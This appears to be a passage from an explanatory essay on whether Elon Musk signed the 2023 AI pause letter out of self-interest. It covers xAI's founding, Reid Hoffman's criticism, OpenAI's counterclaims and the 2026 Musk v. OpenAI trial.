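Tegmark counted the letter as a success anyway. He pointed to the Senate hearings and the AI safety summit that the British government had planned for November, and he thought the letter had made it respectable to worry about AI in public. He still wanted a pause, but he now said it should cover models "more powerful than what we have now" and last until they met agreed safety standards, with no mention of six months. GPT-4 was still the most powerful public model, so the line had not moved, and Google was by then testing the model it hoped would cross that line.

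## Musk and xAI: the charge of self-interest

Musk was more open to the charge of self-interest than most signatories, because he had founded an AI company less than three weeks before FLI released the letter. The Verge obtained the company's Nevada filing and reported in *Elon Musk founds new AI company called X.AI* (2023) that he incorporated it on 9 March 2023. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* gives the same date. Musk was the only director, and Jared Birchall, who ran his family office, was the secretary.

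| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 March 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada |
| 14 March | OpenAI announces GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter |
| 29 March | FLI releases the letter with Musk's signature |
| April | The press finds the Nevada filing |
| 12 July | Musk announces xAI |
| End of September | A six-month pause would have ended |
| November | xAI presents its first model, Grok-1 |

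Accounts of the 2026 trial between Musk and OpenAI disagree about when Musk signed the letter. The Verge's live coverage, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, says he signed shortly before he incorporated xAI, while OpenAI's court filing says he signed days afterwards. OpenAI is right, because Musk incorporated xAI on 9 March, when the public had not yet seen GPT-4 and FLI could hardly have been collecting signatures for a halt at GPT-4's level. Musk therefore already had an AI company when he signed. His entry on the letter listed his affiliations as SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter.

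The company did not stay secret for long. Aaronson's blog post criticising the letter already mentioned that Musk was trying to build a rival chatbot. The Verge's April story also cited a Business Insider report that Musk had bought thousands of graphics processors, the chips AI companies use for training. But the letter was most widely publicised in the last days of March, when few readers could have known about xAI.

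Musk also recruited Igor Babuschkin, formerly of DeepMind, as chief engineer, according to Wikipedia. OpenAI alleges that he spent the months before the July announcement attracting researchers with the promise of a rival to OpenAI.

### The charge in 2023

About a week after the letter came out, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman told CNBC that some of the support for it struck him as less well-intentioned and amounted to "Everyone else slow down, so I can speed up". But he did not name anyone in that sentence, and TweakTown's *LinkedIn co-founder comes out against Elon Musk and his mentality towards AI* reports that he thought many parts of the letter were well-intentioned. His main objection was that slowing down would make AI less safe, because he believed larger models were easier to align with human interests.

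In the same interview, he did say that Musk tended towards an "I must build it with my own hands" approach, as at SpaceX and Tesla. He later linked this to the letter himself, at the Milken Institute's 2023 conference. Teslarati's *LinkedIn co-founder calls out Elon Musk’s call for temporary halt* quotes him as saying that Musk, "while signing that letter", was trying to hire a whole team.

Hoffman had interests of his own, which gave him good reason to oppose the pause if it would have held OpenAI back. *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman says A.I. will destroy jobs* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) describes him as an original funder of OpenAI who had sat on its board. He had only just left that board when he recorded Newcomer's *This Kicked Off With a Dinner With Elon Musk Years Ago*, and he was still on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor.

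But he was also a co-founder of Inflection AI (Fortune, 2023), which was below the GPT-4 threshold. Inflection stood to gain from a pause much as xAI did, so at least one of his investments gave him a reason to support the letter. On CNN's *First Move with Julia Chatterley* (2023), he also opposed the letter on the grounds that a pause would leave the technology to people who did not pause, rather than to those asking the ethical questions. His ties don't affect the factual part of his complaint, that Musk was building an AI company while he called for a pause.

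Journalists also pointed to Musk's money. Reuters used the phrase "Musk-backed campaign" in the headline of its story about the letter's critics. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI, and in 2015 Musk had given the institute $10 million for research grants on AI safety.

That is a good reason to ask whether FLI did its donor a favour. However, FLI was founded in 2014 and Musk donated to it early in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so neither FLI's concern about AI nor Musk's support for FLI began as a move against OpenAI. A large donor can still influence an organisation without drafting its letters, for instance if staff avoid positions he would dislike. Nobody seems to have produced evidence that this happened with the GPT-4 threshold.

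### OpenAI's counterclaims

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. OpenAI countersued on 9 April 2025. Paragraphs 59 to 63 of its filing (OpenAI, 2025) cover the pause letter and the founding of xAI.

OpenAI alleges that Musk "quietly" incorporated xAI in March 2023 and days later "noisily supported" a six-month moratorium on AI more advanced than GPT-4. It argues that the effect would have been "to stall OpenAI while all others, most notably Musk, caught up". OpenAI says that a few weeks later Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential company documents, presenting this as the concern of a former donor and director without disclosing that Musk was building a competitor. When OpenAI tried to restrict how Musk could use the material, the lawyer allegedly warned that OpenAI would "regret this conversation". Two weeks after getting access, Musk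 criticised OpenAI on national television. He announced xAI on 12 July.

All of this comes from one side's lawyers. OpenAI states at the start that its claims about its own acts are based on knowledge and that all its other claims are made "upon information and belief", meaning that it believes them but has yet to prove them.

OpenAI's passage about the letter is also selective. It doesn't mention FLI or any signatory besides Musk, and it attributes FLI's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" to him. It also calls the request a "moratorium", FLI's word for the government-imposed fallback. The phrase "all others" is wrong too, since Google was very probably training Gemini Ultra, a model above the threshold, before the six months were over.

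Taken literally, the sentence about stalling OpenAI is a claim about effect. OpenAI addresses motive two paragraphs earlier, where it accuses Musk of a campaign "designed to take down OpenAI and clear the field for himself". It quotes many of Musk's private emails to support its account of the years up to 2018, but cites no private document about why he signed the letter. This gap proves little because the filing came early in the case, but readers must infer his motive from the dates.

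The alleged demand for documents would be better evidence of competitive intent than Musk's signature on the letter. Confidential papers could have helped xAI immediately, whereas a pause could have helped only if the labs agreed to it. But even if Musk wanted to learn a rival's secrets in April, he might have signed the letter in March for other reasons.

On 12 August 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims (Reuters, *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court*, 2025). At that stage a judge asks whether the allegations would support a legal claim if true, so she was not endorsing OpenAI's version of events.

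OpenAI's surviving counterclaims do not depend on the 2023 pause letter, so a court could rule on them without deciding why Musk signed it. Swift (2025), in *Musk suffers setback in US suit against OpenAI, Microsoft over for-profit transition*, describes them as unfair competition and tortious interference, which means wrongfully disrupting someone's business relationships. They centred on a $97 billion offer for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit, which Musk's side made public in February 2025 and OpenAI called a sham.

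### What Musk said on the stand

The letter came up at the trial in Oakland on 30 April 2026 (The Verge, *An “ongoing conversation” around open source*). Musk had just conceded to OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, that xAI had not released its most advanced models as open source. Savitt then asked why Musk hadn't disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of other people had signed it.

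Both statements are true, but they hardly answer the question, and the reply did not explain why Musk had signed. An open letter relies on the reputation of its signatories, so readers would have wanted to know that one of the most famous was a future competitor of OpenAI, the company most obviously affected.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt also implied, over hours of questioning, that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge. Musk presented himself as a long-standing campaigner who had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety.

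The judge kept the trial from addressing whether such fears were justified. "This is not a trial on the safety of AI," she told the lawyers, according to Piedmont Exedra. When Musk's counsel, Steven Molo, insisted that the risk of extinction was real, she said it was "also ironic that your client is developing the same technology".

On 18 May the jury found unanimously that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jurors did not rule on the merits and answered only the questions about the deadline on the verdict form (The Decoder, 2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once.

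The jury's finding that Musk sued too late doesn't show why he sued, or why he signed the letter in 2023. The jury had to decide when he knew enough to sue, and a person can miss a deadline with good motives or bad ones. Savitt was therefore wrong to say outside the court that the finding confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", as quoted in WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

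Musk said he would appeal. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported that both sides were turning to a possible second phase of the trial, on Musk's claims that OpenAI and Microsoft broke competition law. None of these reports mentions a ruling on OpenAI's counterclaims, so the verdict apparently left them undecided.

### Why Musk might have signed

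Musk had explained himself more fully long before the trial, at the VivaTech conference in France on 16 June 2023. "I didn’t think anyone would actually agree to the pause," he said, but he had wanted to put his view on record. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) also reports that he again called for strong regulation. He thought AI would most likely turn out well, but saw a risk of catastrophe.

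If Musk was telling the truth about not expecting a pause, he can't have been counting on one to stop OpenAI. But by June the call for a pause had plainly failed, so he had nothing to lose by playing down his hopes for it. His explanation also makes his signature weaker evidence of concern, because someone who expects no pause can call for one and keep hiring without giving anything up. He might also have hoped that the letter would hurt OpenAI's reputation or draw unwelcome attention from regulators, even if no lab stopped.

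xAI would have gained something from a real pause. In March it had no model, so the threshold would not have restricted it, and it could have hired people and bought chips while OpenAI waited. But it would not have caught up in six months. It presented Grok-1 only in November, after such a pause would have ended, and even that model probably took less training compute than GPT-4. A pause of a year or two, which the letter's wording allowed, would have been far more useful to xAI. Musk could reasonably have seen an advantage in the proposal, though it was a poor plan for overtaking OpenAI quickly.

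Musk had a grievance against OpenAI. The company's filing quotes him in 2017 demanding that he "unequivocally have initial control" of its planned for-profit company. His co-founders refused. According to Sherwood News, after OpenAI had reached a valuation of $20 billion, Musk texted Altman to complain that he had provided most of the early funding and had no shares. "This is a bait and switch," he wrote. OpenAI says he had turned down an offer of shares. A few months after the text, he founded xAI and signed the letter.

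This makes the charge against Musk believable, but the same facts fit another explanation. Musk had funded AI safety research since 2015 and had helped found OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google with the technology. He may have been sincerely afraid of AI and also convinced that he was the right person to build it, which is close to what Hoffman meant by "my own hands". Someone who believed both would want everyone else to slow down without feeling like a hypocrite. We can't tell from his signature which explanation is right, because his fears and his business interests both gave him reason to sign.

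Musk could have made his good faith easier to believe by disclosing xAI in March, or by promising that it would accept the same limit as OpenAI. He seems to have done neither. The failure to disclose counts against him, though new companies often keep their plans private for commercial reasons. Self-interest probably made it easier for him to sign, but there is no good evidence that it was his main reason.

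The evidence of self-interest is even weaker for the people who wrote the letter. FLI says its own staff wrote it, not Musk, and the two advisers it named, Bengio and Russell, were academics not known for running rival labs. Musk's side later called Russell as an expert witness at the 2026 trial, which a critic could see as a sign of an alliance. But the trial came three years after the letter, and Russell was already known for his warnings about uncontrolled AI, so Musk's lawyers had an obvious reason to choose him.

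Another signatory, Emad Mostaque, had interests much like Musk's. He ran Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the GPT-4 threshold would probably not have stopped its work either. But he signed as the company's chief executive, so anyone reading the list could take that into account. Semafor reported that he did not agree with everything in the letter but thought the current speed of the AI race was "not safe".
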